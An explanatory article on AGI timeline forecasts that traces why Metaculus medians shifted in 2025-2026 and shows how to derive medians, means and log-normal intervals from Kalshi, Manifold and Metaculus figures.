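Metaculus publishes a median without the reasons behind it. Members can add "key factors" to a question and vote on them, but these are a poor guide to members' reasoning. On 30 October 2025, the top-voted factor on the weak-AI question was a Chinese war over Taiwan, which members had marked as bringing the date earlier. A joke about an AI studying at an art school in Vienna came second, with 22 votes. The explanations below come from people who publish their own forecasts or comment on other people's, and may not reflect the views of the 1,900 members behind the median.

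Wiblin starts with the optimism of early 2025. OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. They could do many things that earlier models had failed at badly. In January 2025 Sam Altman said OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic gave dates only a few years away. This fits the Metaculus median, which moved 15 months earlier between the start of the year and 22 February.

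The optimism depended partly on training these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever it did when it succeeded. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Many people in the industry hoped that the skills would carry over to messier work. During 2025 they found that models had become much better at mathematics and coding but still could not reliably book a flight or organise an event. One senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had ruled out a plausible route to very fast progress.

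Analysts also began to think that much of the improvement could not be repeated. According to Wiblin, more than two-thirds of it came from giving models more time to think. Going from no thinking time to one minute was feasible, but the world did not have enough chips to go to ten minutes or a hundred for ordinary use. More reinforcement learning also appeared to require a lot of computing power, because a model may write hundreds of pages of reasoning and learn only whether the final answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that this kind of training might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as the earlier method of training models to predict the next word of a text.

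Another argument concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, so a laboratory might need a great deal of help from AI just to keep progressing at the same rate. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast progress, left this effect out of its first model. Adding it moved the forecast dates one to two years later.

Wiblin was not sure the pessimists were right. AI companies had run into diminishing returns several times before, and each time they had found something else to scale up. He recorded the episode on 29 January 2026 and later said it might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published.

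### Why the dates moved earlier in 2026

By then programmers were already changing their minds about AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin traces this to Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that became popular for coding in December 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, had dismissed agents as "slop" in October, but two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

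Measurements also supported this. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks how long a person would need to do the software tasks that models can complete half the time. That length doubled every seven months until the middle of 2024, and every four months afterwards. The worry about thinking time also weakened, because Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found that a successful AI run on METR's tasks still cost only about 3% of what a person would cost, even as the tasks got longer. Models were thinking for longer mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks.

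*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives the most precise account of why a forecast changed. The three belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and they forecast when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than give up AI coding tools. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this event moved from late 2029 to the middle of 2028 in three months, for two main reasons. First, he now estimated that the length of task AI can handle, as measured by METR, doubles every 4 months instead of every 5.5, which means it grows eightfold in a year instead of about 4.5 times. Second, he changed his judgement of how capable AI must be to replace the engineers. He had thought it would need to complete tasks that take a person three years, with 80% reliability, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut this to one year.

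The timing of the Metaculus move is harder to explain. Kokotajlo and colleagues published on 2 April 2026, but on 20 June the general-AI median was still February 2033, only nine months earlier than in January. The median later moved further than these forecasters' own dates did. Wiblin said in a 3 July recording that his timeline had shortened by about a year since January, which he thought was typical of people who follow the subject closely. On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier. Metaculus members may have responded late to the evidence from the spring. They may also have reacted to events in the summer and autumn, such as the release of GPT-6 Astra in September.

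On 6 December the key factors on the Metaculus general-AI question included a newer post from the AI Futures Project, dated 10 November and titled in part "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The post may have contributed to the final seven-month shift in the forecast date, but it cannot explain the earlier shift of more than two years, which had happened by late October, before the post appeared.

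The weak-AI date may have had a more specific cause, because its main obstacle is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster's review of ten predictions for the year, found in August that events had already disproved the prediction that AI would not match a typical ten-year-old at Pokémon or a similarly difficult game without special training. In June, Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours of play. *Montezuma's Revenge* is a different game, but the Metaculus limit of 100 hours looks easier to meet after that result.

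Some of the evidence from 2026 pointed to later dates. In July, Wiblin described a San Francisco shop managed by an AI. The shop's bank balance had fallen from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. On a new test that simulates a month of office work, the best model met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time. He therefore still thought it quite possible that AI would take until the mid-2030s to automate AI research.

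Almost all the reasons these forecasters gave for later or earlier dates concern software and office work, so they bear only indirectly on the robotics condition in the Metaculus general-AI question. Progress in coding could make that question resolve sooner if AI researchers then solve robotics quickly, or if the question's judge is lenient about the model car.

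## Working out a central date from contract prices

A reader can calculate a median date from Kalshi's contracts on OpenAI, but only with an assumption about the years after the last deadline.

*Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) explains which quantity each type of contract reveals. The price of a contract with a fixed payment, like Kalshi's, gives a probability. If the payment grows with the outcome, such as $1 for every percentage point of a candidate's vote, the price gives a mean. An even-money bet with a movable cutoff gives a median, because traders move the cutoff until they think both sides are equally likely to win. A series of fixed-payment contracts with different deadlines can also give the median if the deadlines extend far enough.

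### Turning prices into yearly chances

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the deadlines and note the day of the prices.
2. Treat each price as the cumulative probability by its deadline.
3. Check that the probabilities never fall as the deadline moves later.
4. Convert them into a yearly chance for each period, meaning the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before.
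5. Find the date at which the curve crosses 50%. If the last price is below 50%, extend the curve and state the assumption behind the extension.

The table applies the first four steps to Kalshi's prices of 3 April 2026, as Solflare copied them.

| Period | Probability of an announcement by the end | Probability of none by the end | Probability that it comes in this period | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
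| 3 April to 31 December 2026 | 15% | 85% | 15% | About 20% |
| 2027 | 26% | 74% | 11% | 13% |
| 2028 and 2029 | 44% | 56% | 18% | 13% |
| After 2029, or never | No contract | | 56% | Unknown |

A contract deadline of "before 2030" means by 31 December 2029. A reader who takes it to mean "by the end of 2030" will place the last part of the curve a year too late.

The prices pass the check in the third step because they rise from 15% to 26% to 44%. They should rise, since any announcement before 2028 is also an announcement before 2030. If the 2028 contract cost 30 cents and the 2030 contract cost 27, a trader could buy No on the first for 70 cents and Yes on the second for 27. The pair would cost 97 cents and be guaranteed to pay at least $1.

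Such contradictions seem to be rare in busy markets. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) examined 12,573 daily readings of Polymarket contract series on geopolitical conflicts. A later deadline was more than two cents cheaper than an earlier one in only 0.6% of them. Where prices fall as deadlines get later, Fan and colleagues replace them with the closest sequence that never falls. In the example above, both contracts would become 28.5%.

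The yearly chance comes from the third column of the table:

yearly chance = 1 − (probability of none by the end ÷ probability of none by the start)^(1 ÷ length in years)

For 2028 and 2029, the ratio is 0.56 ÷ 0.74, or about 0.757. Traders therefore gave OpenAI a 75.7% chance of making no announcement in those two years, provided it had made none before. The square root of 0.757 is 0.87, so the chance of an announcement is 13% a year. Dividing the 18 points in the fourth column by two gives 9% a year, which is too low because it includes the cases in which OpenAI has already made its announcement before 2028.

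The first period lasts only nine months. A 15% chance in nine months corresponds to almost 20% in a full year, so traders considered an announcement somewhat more likely in 2026 than in any of the next three years. It's hard to tell whether they had a specific reason or the nearest contract was slightly overpriced.

### Where the curve crosses 50%

If the 50% mark falls between two deadlines, the reader can interpolate. Fan and colleagues do this by assuming that, until the event happens, its chance of happening is the same every day between the deadlines. The Kalshi series doesn't reach 50%, but it passes 25% on about 26 November 2027 by this method, or 28 November by a straight line between the two prices. The choice of method makes little difference inside the series because the prices on both sides constrain the curve.

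The last Kalshi price is 44%, so the median is after 2029. The prices establish nothing more precise than that. To name a year, the reader has to assume a yearly chance for 2030 and beyond:

years from the last deadline to the median = ln(*S* ÷ 0.5) ÷ −ln(1 − *h*)

Here *S* is the probability of no announcement by the last deadline, *h* is the assumed yearly chance, and ln is the natural logarithm. With *S* = 0.56 and *h* = 0.13, the answer is 0.113 ÷ 0.139, or about 0.81 years. If the yearly chance stays at 13%, the median is therefore in late October 2030, but other assumptions give very different dates.

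| Assumed yearly chance after 2029 | Median date |
|---|---|
| 26% (doubles) | May 2030 |
| 13% (stays the same) | October 2030 |
| 6.5% (halves) | September 2031 |
| 3% | September 2033 |
| 1% | April 2041 |

All five rows are consistent with every price on Kalshi's list. No contract in the series covers the years after 2029, so nobody trading in it has bet on which row is right. A writer who reports that "traders expect OpenAI to announce AGI in 2031" may have used these prices correctly, but the year comes from the writer's own assumption.

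The result is also sensitive to the last price. If the 2030 contract had traded at 46 cents instead of 44, the same method would give a median in late June 2030, and at 42 cents it would give March 2031. A four-cent difference, easily within the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices in a quiet market, moves the median by about nine months.

### Is a constant yearly chance reasonable?

The usual starting point is to assume a constant yearly chance, because this needs only one number. *ForesightFlow* (2026), a paper on detecting trades based on leaked information, uses this assumption for contracts with deadlines and calls it "a deliberately weak baseline". It estimates the rate from similar markets where the event did happen. There is no comparable sample for AGI, so the rate has to come from the contract series.

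There is a good argument that the yearly chance should fall over time. Suppose half of traders think present methods are nearly sufficient and put the yearly chance at 30%, while the other half think something important is missing and put it at 2%. The combined chance in the first year is 16%. After four years without an announcement, the weight on the optimistic view has fallen from 50% to about 21%, and the combined yearly chance is about 8%, even though each view assumes a constant rate. By this reasoning, the row in which the chance halves is at least as plausible as the one in which it stays at 13%.

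The chance might rise over time because AI systems improve every year, and because OpenAI could more easily announce AGI as its products come closer to its own definition. We can't tell from the prices whether these reasons outweigh the reasons against a rising chance.

*ForesightFlow* suggests a Weibull curve as a refinement, which lets the yearly chance rise or fall smoothly over time. A Weibull curve through the first and last Kalshi prices has a slowly falling yearly chance and puts the median in mid-December 2030, less than two months later than the constant-chance date. This estimate assumes that the trend from 2026 to 2029 continues.

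Fan and colleagues provide some evidence on how informative the shape of such a curve is. They scored Polymarket's contract series with a logarithmic rule, like the one Metaculus uses, and split the score into a part for whether an event happens and a part for when. Only about one eighth of the information in the prices concerned timing. On timing, the prices did slightly better than assuming a constant daily chance, but the difference could have been luck. A Weibull curve based on how quickly similar events had happened did worse than the constant chance.

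In the Polymarket events, nearly all the information about timing came from days when the contract with the latest deadline traded at 50 cents or more. Kalshi's contract with the latest deadline was at 44 cents. The Polymarket events were things like military strikes and ceasefires, often only weeks away, so the finding may not apply to a question about AI that spans several years. Still, it is a reason not to read much into the difference between a 20% chance in 2026 and a 13% chance afterwards.

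Fan and colleagues also took 50 events and read a date from the prices one day before each event happened. For eight events, no deadline had reached 50%. For the other 42, the date was typically 18 days too late. But they chose events that were about to happen, and a forecaster who didn't know that would naturally have given a later date. The result shows that prices seldom pinpoint a date, but it doesn't suggest that medians for AGI are too late.

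### How a chance of "never" changes the answer

OpenAI might never announce AGI, because it could drop the term, merge with another company or go out of business. If the chance that it never makes the announcement is *n*, the cumulative curve levels off at 1 − *n* instead of rising to 100%. Based on Kalshi's prices, *n* could be as high as 56%, the probability of no announcement by the end of 2029.

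The next table assumes that if OpenAI eventually makes an announcement, the chance of it coming is the same each year. In each row, that chance matches the prices for 2028 and 2029.

| Chance that OpenAI never announces AGI | Median date |
|---|---|
| 0% | October 2030 |
| 30% | End of December 2030 |
| 45% | August 2031 |
| 50% or more | None |

A 30% chance of "never" delays the median by only two months. The prices up to 2029 stay the same, so if some of the remaining probability belongs to "never", the rest has to fall on earlier dates. The delay becomes much larger as the chance of "never" nears 50%. At 49% the median is in January 2033, and at 50% the curve never quite reaches the halfway mark. A median date for an AGI announcement therefore assumes that an announcement will probably happen eventually, which the Kalshi prices don't establish.

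To estimate when the event will happen if it does happen, Fan and colleagues divide every price by the price for the latest deadline. For Kalshi, 15 ÷ 44 is 34% and 26 ÷ 44 is 59%, so the halfway point falls in August 2027. That is more than three years earlier than October 2030, although both dates come from the same prices. The August 2027 date applies only if OpenAI makes an announcement before 2030, which traders thought was less likely than not, so quoting it without that condition would be badly misleading.

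### Why the mean depends on the last bucket

Some sites and studies report a mean instead of a median. To calculate one, a reader divides the outcomes into ranges and gives each a representative value. Angelini (2026), in *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs*, does this with Kalshi's contracts on monthly US inflation. The difference between neighbouring contract prices gives the probability of each range, and the range's midpoint is its value. The ranges at the ends have no outer limit and so no midpoint. Angelini bases their values on the width of the neighbouring range, and notes that this choice affects the mean when the end ranges hold a lot of probability.

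In the OpenAI series, the last bucket, which covers everything after 2029, holds 56% of the probability. The neighbouring bucket is two years wide, so a similar rule would place the last bucket half that width past the final deadline, at about the start of 2031. The mean would then be August 2029, which is too early to be a central date because the same prices make it more likely than not that OpenAI will announce nothing before 2030. Dating the last bucket to 2040 instead moves the mean to 2034, and dating it to 2060 moves the mean to late 2045.

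The median also lies beyond the last deadline, so the contract prices don't determine it either. But it depends only on when the cumulative probability rises from 44% to 50%, while the mean depends on the dates of all the remaining 56%. If the exchange added a contract with a later deadline and it traded above 50 cents, the median would lie between the current last deadline and the new one, but the mean would still depend on the value assigned to the last bucket.

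### Manifold's headline year

The stated aim of *AGI When?* is to find the Manifold community's median prediction, but the year at the top of the page is a mean.

When the headline date was 2031, the years 2025 to 2029 had 62% of the probability. If those early years averaged 2027, the other 38% must have averaged about 2037. These later dates pulled the headline date at least two years past the median.

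Manifold's headline date is earlier than a true mean would be, because the calculation counts any arrival after 2049 as an arrival in 2049. In one trader's rough calculation, the last bucket, which covers 2049 and later, held 3% of the probability. Counting that 3% as 2100 instead would have moved the headline date a year and a half later.

A mean also moves more easily than a median. In a copy of the page with comments from about 2024, a trader complained that one player could swing the expected year and that 2043 cost three times as much as the years next to it. The trader then saw 2043 jump to 13%, according to Manifold. Moving ten points of probability from 2030 to 2043 raises the mean by 1.3 years, but leaves the median unchanged if 62% of the probability lies before 2030. This makes the median a better summary of a market with few active traders.

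The difference between mean and median can't explain every odd headline date, though. By 9 May 2026 the page showed 2046. If half the probability had been on 2040 or earlier, the mean could have been at most 2045, even with the other half on 2050, the end of the scale. Assuming Manifold still calculated the headline in the same way, the median must also have been after 2040, so a reader who doubts such a late date would have to doubt the prices too.

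### Did the press mistake a mean for a median?

The 2036 date that The Information gave for Manifold traders in about December 2025 may also have been a mean. The reporter called it "a coin flip" whether the real date would be earlier or later, which is true only if 2036 was the median. The reporter didn't name the market that the date came from.

The most likely source is the headline of *AGI When?*. The page showed 2034 in May 2025, and Manifold displayed "2036 expected" in a copy from March 2026, so a reading of 2036 in December would fit. The median could be much earlier than a headline of 2036. For example, if half the probability were on 2029 and the other half averaged 2043, the mean would be 2036, but traders would see an even chance of AGI by the end of 2029.

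Manifold's separate yes-or-no markets also point to an earlier date. A trader commenting on the market for AGI before 2029 read the series as putting the median "somewhere in 2028". The comment is undated and may be much older than the press report. The series also uses a broader definition of AGI than a Turing test, so it is only weak evidence about the median in *AGI When?*.

The reporter may have added up the yearly probabilities and found a median of 2036, or used another market. But 2036 matches the headline, so the reporter more likely than not made a mistake. Without the yearly probabilities from that day, it is best to treat 2036 as probably a mean and not compare it directly with a Metaculus median.

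## Reading the interval around a date

On 30 October 2025, the Metaculus forecast for general AI had a median of June 2033 and a 50% interval from 13 October 2028 to June 2045. It is a good example because it includes both ends of the interval and more than a year has passed since. Metaculus displayed these dates beside its easier question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020).

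### What an interval means

The level of an interval is the probability inside it. In the October 2025 forecast, general AI had a 25% chance of arriving before 13 October 2028, a 50% chance of arriving between then and June 2045, and a 25% chance of arriving later or never. An 80% interval leaves out 10% at each end, and a 90% interval leaves out 5%. If a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, half of their 50% intervals will miss, so a single miss is weak evidence against them.

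The ends of the ranges around AGI dates are percentiles of a probability curve that people drew or that traders' prices imply, and "confidence" here just means probability. Statisticians use "confidence interval" in a narrower sense, for a range calculated from a sample of data, and no such sample exists for the arrival of AGI.

A confidence interval consists of a range and the probability that the outcome falls within it. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022), a review of how people interpret uncertain statements, gives the example of a rain forecast. "0–4 mm" is a range, and it becomes a confidence interval only when the forecaster adds how likely it is. Similarly, "2028 to 2045" is incomplete without a probability, such as 50%.

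Readers also have to guess how the probability is spread inside a range. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research by Dieckmann and colleagues in which people who saw only a range split fairly evenly between treating every value as equally likely and treating the middle as more likely. A few thought the extremes were the most likely.

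In the October 2025 forecast, the 4.7 years before the median of June 2033 hold as much of the probability as the 12 years after it. The first of these readings would put the midpoint in early 2037, more than three and a half years after the median. Adding a best estimate helps people somewhat, but it may also lead them to imagine a bell curve, which is the wrong shape for an arrival date. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review that covers the same experiments, reports that more people imagined this shape when they were shown a best estimate or a picture of a bell curve.

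Metaculus' published interval runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile, which leaves out equal probability at each end only by convention. The period from 30 October 2025 to June 2033 also held about 50% of the probability, and it is less than half as long. A writer could call either one "a 50% range", so it matters which percentiles an interval runs between.

### Why a bell curve is the wrong picture

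A bell curve, or normal distribution, is symmetrical around its centre and has no limit on either side. It suits quantities such as measurement errors, which are as likely to be too high as too low. The arrival date of an event that hasn't happened yet can't be in the past, but there is no limit on how late it can be.

The October 2025 forecast shows how badly a bell curve fits. The distance between the quartiles of a bell curve is 1.349 standard deviations, so:

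standard deviation = (75th percentile − 25th percentile) ÷ 1.349 = 16.7 years ÷ 1.349 = 12.4 years

The forecast was made on 30 October 2025, and its median was 7.6 years later, or 0.62 standard deviations. About 27% of a bell curve lies more than 0.62 standard deviations below its centre, so a bell curve with this median and width puts about a 27% chance on general AI having arrived before the forecast was made.

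A small probability on past dates would be defensible, because Metaculus could decide later that an existing system had already qualified. But hardly anyone in October 2025 thought there was a 27% chance of that.

Scientists make the same mistake with ordinary data. In *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, Limpert and Stahel (2011) propose a simple test, which is to subtract two standard deviations from the mean and check whether the result is possible. One study reported the insulin concentration in rats' blood as 296 ± 172. The test gives −48, and a bell curve would imply that 4% of the rats had negative insulin concentrations. The October 2025 forecast also fails the test, because two standard deviations before June 2033 is the autumn of 2008.

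Limpert and Stahel recommend the log-normal curve, which is a bell curve for the logarithm of a quantity. It can't go below zero, and it has a long tail on the high side. It measures spread in ratios instead of differences, so twice the median and half the median are equally far from the centre. For the rats, it replaces the impossible range with 87 to 753.

Limpert and Stahel also explain that many small effects produce a bell curve when they add up and a log-normal curve when they multiply. Cell division multiplies, for example, so a population of a million bacteria would have been two million with one more division and half a million with one fewer.

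Uncertainty about the wait for AGI is probably better expressed as a factor than as a fixed number of years. The wait depends on how much progress is still needed and how fast progress is, and forecasters tend to be uncertain about both by some factor. Someone who expects an eight-year wait but could be wrong about the speed by a factor of two should consider waits of four and sixteen years, which are four years before the central estimate and eight years after it.

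### Fitting a log-normal curve to the October 2025 forecast

The first step is to convert the dates into waiting times from the day of the forecast, because a log-normal curve starts at zero.

| Percentile | Date | Wait from 30 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 25th | 13 October 2028 | 2.95 years |
| 50th (median) | June 2033 | 7.6 years |
| 75th | June 2045 | 19.6 years |

The median wait is 2.6 times the first figure, and the last figure is 2.6 times the median wait. These ratios are equal, as a log-normal curve requires. The first and last figures are 4.7 and 12 years from the median, whereas a bell curve would put them at equal distances.

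Two formulas give the rest of the curve. Here *m* is the median wait and *s* is the log standard deviation, which measures the spread of the logarithm of the wait:

*s* = ln(wait to 75th percentile ÷ wait to 25th percentile) ÷ 1.349

wait to any percentile = *m* × e^(*z* × *s*)

The value of *z* is the number of standard deviations between a percentile and the centre of a bell curve. It is ±0.674 for the ends of a 50% interval, ±1.282 for an 80% interval and ±1.645 for a 90% interval. A spreadsheet can calculate it for any other percentile.

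For the October 2025 forecast, *s* is ln(19.6 ÷ 2.95) ÷ 1.349, or about 1.40. The 80% interval extends a factor of e^(1.282 × 1.40), or about 6, on either side of the median wait of 7.6 years, so it runs from about 15 months to about 46 years.

| Level | Bell curve | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | February 2025 to October 2041 | October 2028 to June 2045 |
| 80% | August 2017 to April 2049 | February 2027 to 2071 |
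| 90% | February 2013 to October 2053 | August 2026 to 2102 |

All three of the bell curve's intervals start before the forecast was made and end too soon. The bell curve gives a 10% chance that general AI will arrive after April 2049, while the log-normal curve gives more than 20%.

The log-normal 50% interval matches Metaculus' dates because it was calculated from them. The 80% and 90% intervals are estimates, and their late ends are the least certain because they depend on how quickly the curve falls after 2045, which the quartiles don't determine.

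An older reading allows a check on the tail. On 22 February 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) showed 1.7% of the probability after 25 December 2199, the end of its range. A bell curve through that day's quartiles puts practically nothing there, a log-normal curve puts 1.1%, and a log-logistic curve, which is similar to a log-normal one but has a heavier tail, puts 2.4%. The real tail was between the last two, possibly because some members thought general AI would never arrive.

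Using the log-logistic curve for the October 2025 forecast moves the late end of the 80% interval from 2071 to 2076, but the early end only from February 2027 to the end of 2026. It is therefore reasonable to quote the early end to within a few months, but the late end only as "around the 2070s".

### The same calculation with newer figures

The October 2025 forecast fits a log-normal curve unusually well. In the other readings of the same question, the two ratios differ slightly, but they are still much closer to each other than the two differences in years are.

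| Read on | Median wait | Median ÷ 25th percentile | 75th percentile ÷ median | Log standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | 5.1 years | 3.1 | 2.6 | 1.55 |
| 30 October 2025 | 7.6 years | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.40 |
| 20 June 2026 | 6.7 years | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.26 |
| Late July to late October 2026 | 4.0 to 4.3 years | 2.6 to 2.9 | 2.4 to 2.5 | 1.34 to 1.45 |

The last row has ranges because the exact day of the reading is unknown, and three months matter when the 25th percentile is only about a year and a half away. On that day, Metaculus showed a median of 8 November 2030 and a 50% interval from 26 March 2028 to October 2036. A log-normal curve gives an 80% interval from about May or June 2027 to the early 2050s. A bell curve would give one from September 2022 to December 2038, with about a quarter of the probability before the day of the reading.

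On 6 December 2026, Metaculus showed a median of 15 April 2030 but no interval. If the spread, measured in ratios, had stayed the same since the previous reading, the 50% interval would run from about the end of March 2028 to sometime in 2035, and the 80% interval from mid-2027 to the late 2040s. These intervals are estimates, not Metaculus' own figures.

In another Metaculus question, forecasters directly estimate a waiting time, the number of months between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent one. On 30 October 2025, the median on Anthony's page was 32.8 months, with a 50% interval from 9.46 to 135. The median is 3.5 times the lower figure, and the upper figure is 4.1 times the median. A bell curve with this median and width would give a 36% chance of superintelligence arriving before the weaker system it is supposed to follow. Although the forecasters entered months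 rather than dates, their answers were still lopsided, roughly like a log-normal curve.

The lopsided result is a little surprising, because Metaculus members build their forecasts from bell-shaped curves. A member who draws one wide curve around 2033 will put some probability in the past unless they cut it off. The shape suggests that many members combine several curves, or that members center their curves on very different dates.

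### Updating an interval as time passes

Suppose a forecaster learns nothing about AI for a year except that AGI has not arrived. The forecast still has to change, because the probability on that year has to go somewhere. The forecaster removes it and scales up the rest so that the total is 100% again. If *F* is the share of the old curve that has passed, then:

new percentile *p* = old percentile *F* + *p* × (1 − *F*)

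For the new median, *p* is 50%. If 10% of the old curve has passed, the new median is the old 55th percentile. If half has passed, it is the old 75th percentile. For example, an undated copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) had a median of 7 February 2027 and a 75th percentile of 4 December 2029. If the event had not happened by the median date and nothing else had changed, the new median would be 4 December 2029.

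The October 2025 forecast can be updated to 6 December 2026 in three steps:

1. The time that has passed is 1.10 years. On the log-normal curve this is ln(1.10 ÷ 7.6) ÷ 1.40 = −1.38 standard deviations from the centre, so 8.4% of the probability has gone.
2. The new median is at 8.4% + 0.5 × 91.6%, which is the old curve's 54.2nd percentile.
3. The value of *z* for that percentile is 0.106, so the wait is 7.6 × e^(0.106 × 1.40), or about 8.8 years from October 2025.

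This puts the median in about September 2034. The same method moves the 25th percentile from October 2028 to September 2029, and the 75th from June 2045 to June 2047. These dates depend on how much probability the forecasters had put on the first 13 months, which is also an estimate. If they had put 4% on those months instead of 8.4%, the new median would be January 2034.

The median moves later by about 15 months in just over 13 months, so the remaining wait is slightly longer at the end than at the beginning. With a curve this wide, a consistent forecast should behave this way if no news arrives, though people sometimes mock AGI forecasts because the date seems to stay the same distance away. Each year without AGI shifts probability from the faster routes to the slower ones.

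The actual forecast moved earlier instead. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* had a median of 15 April 2030 on 6 December 2026. That is three years and two months earlier than the published median of June 2033, and almost four and a half years earlier than September 2034, where the median should have been without news. The second figure better measures how much the events of those 13 months changed forecasters' minds.

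It assumes, however, that members keep their forecasts up to date. According to Metaculus, a member's forecast stays in place until the member changes it, so an old forecast can still put probability on dates that have passed. This seems to have happened with the forecast for the launch of a "Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI". Between late July and late October 2026, Metaculus displayed a 50% interval starting on 10 July 2026, so a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed. A few of the 91 forecasters, though, may have thought that such a project had started without being recognised.

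If nobody had removed the dates that had already passed from their general-AI forecasts, the median without news would have stayed at June 2033. News therefore moved the median by somewhere from three years and two months to almost four and a half years. "News" here has to include everything except the passage of time, such as new members joining or existing members reinterpreting the criteria.

The early end of the interval needs the same correction. In the reading from late July to late October 2026, it had moved less than seven months earlier, to 26 March 2028. Without news, it should have moved later, to between April and July 2029. After adjusting for the months that had passed without general AI, the old curve would have given a 14% to 17% chance of its arrival by 26 March 2028. The new forecast gave 25%. Forecasters had come to consider an early arrival considerably more likely, a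 change that the published dates alone understate.

The median can stay the same even when forecasters' opinions have changed. The median date for general AI was April 2030 in both February 2025 and December 2026. But updating the February 2025 curve for the 21 months that passed without general AI moves its median to around the middle of 2033. The December 2026 median is about three years earlier than that, so forecasters had become more optimistic about the speed of progress.

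### Common misreadings

In the October 2025 forecast, the most likely year came well before the median of June 2033, though people often assume the two are the same. The forecast put 25% of the probability on the three years before October 2028, an average of 8.5% a year. The average fell to 5.4% a year from then to June 2033, and to 2.1% a year over the next 12 years. On the log-normal curve, the most likely calendar year was 2027, with 9.5%, while 2033 had only 3.7%. The exact peak depends on the choice of curve, but the decline in the averages follows from the quartiles alone.

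The mode of a forecast is its most likely year. In a discussion titled *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, someone wrote that the scenario *AI 2027* was faster than its authors considered most likely. One author replied that it was faster than their median, not their mode, which was around 2027 or 2028 for most of them. An author can therefore set a scenario in the most likely year and still think AGI will probably take longer.

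Another participant in that discussion pointed out that repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next can give the wrong mode. Suppose AGI requires two stages, and each has a 50% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking three and a 20% chance of taking six. Adding the most likely length of each stage gives a total of two years, which has a 25% chance. A total of four years is more likely, at 30%, because either stage could be the one that takes three years.

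Leaving out the level of an interval can make a forecast look about twice as certain as it is. If someone quotes "October 2028 to June 2045" without saying it is a 50% interval, a reader who is used to 80% intervals will assume a 10% chance of a later date instead of 25%. They would also calculate a log standard deviation of 0.74 instead of 1.40. Comparisons need the level too, because a survey's 80% interval will usually be wider than a platform's 50% interval even if the two groups have identical views.

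An event can happen before the early end of its forecast interval. The October 2025 forecast gave a one-in-four chance that general AI would arrive before the interval began. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, an older analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that five of seven resolved date questions about AI had resolved before their 25th percentile. That doesn't prove that forecasters predicted dates that were too late, because 34 other date questions were still open, and questions whose events happen early are the first to resolve.

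The late end of the interval isn't a deadline either, and quoting only one end changes the reader's impression. Teigen notes that "more than 100 people" suggests a crowd, while "less than 200" suggests a disappointing turnout, though both could describe the same event. Similarly, the same forecast can be reported as "AGI could arrive as early as 2028" or "AGI may not arrive until 2045."

Finally, writers attach a single plus-or-minus figure to a lopsided range, though one figure can't describe both sides. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, cites a Metaculus forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2031 and describes the uncertainty in AGI forecasts as "±15-20 years". Applied to 2031, that gives a range beginning between 2011 and 2016. The same page says that 80% intervals run from 2026 to 2045 or later, which is from five years before 2031 to at least 14 years after it.

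Writing an interval as plus or minus some number of years is accurate enough when the spread is small compared with the wait. As *Analyzing lognormal data* notes, log-normal curves with a small spread are almost symmetrical. For an event ten years away, a factor of 1.1 either way gives 9.1 to 11 years, which is close to "ten years, plus or minus one." The factor in the October 2025 forecast is 2.6, so its interval extends much further after the central estimate than before it.

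Limpert and Stahel suggest a "times-divide" sign for such cases. *The Times–Divide Expression* tested it on records such as the number of calls to nurses and found that it gave a centre closer to the median than a plus-or-minus description did. The paper recommends the method even for skewed data that are not exactly log-normal, which describes most of the Metaculus readings. Expressed this way, the October 2025 forecast was a wait of 7.6 years, multiplied or divided by 2.6 for a 50% interval and by about 6 for an 80% interval.

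## What the width of an interval measures

The October 2025 interval for general AI, from October 2028 to June 2045, is almost 17 years wide. It could be that wide because every forecaster was very unsure, or because confident forecasters disagreed with one another. On a chart, a similar-looking band around the same median could instead show how much the median would change if other people had made the forecasts.

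| What the band measures | Question it concerns | Effect of adding similar forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| One forecaster's uncertainty | When does this person think AGI could arrive? | None |
| Disagreement | How far apart are the forecasters' central dates? | None, on average |
| Statistical error of the average | How much would the average date change with a different group of similar people? | The band narrows |

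The interval that Metaculus publishes combines individual uncertainty and disagreement. It doesn't measure the statistical error of the average.

### How Metaculus pools its members' curves

According to *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024), the bell-shaped components that members combine are logistic curves, which have slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution. Metaculus also adds an even layer, about 1% of the total, to every curve to prevent extreme scores.

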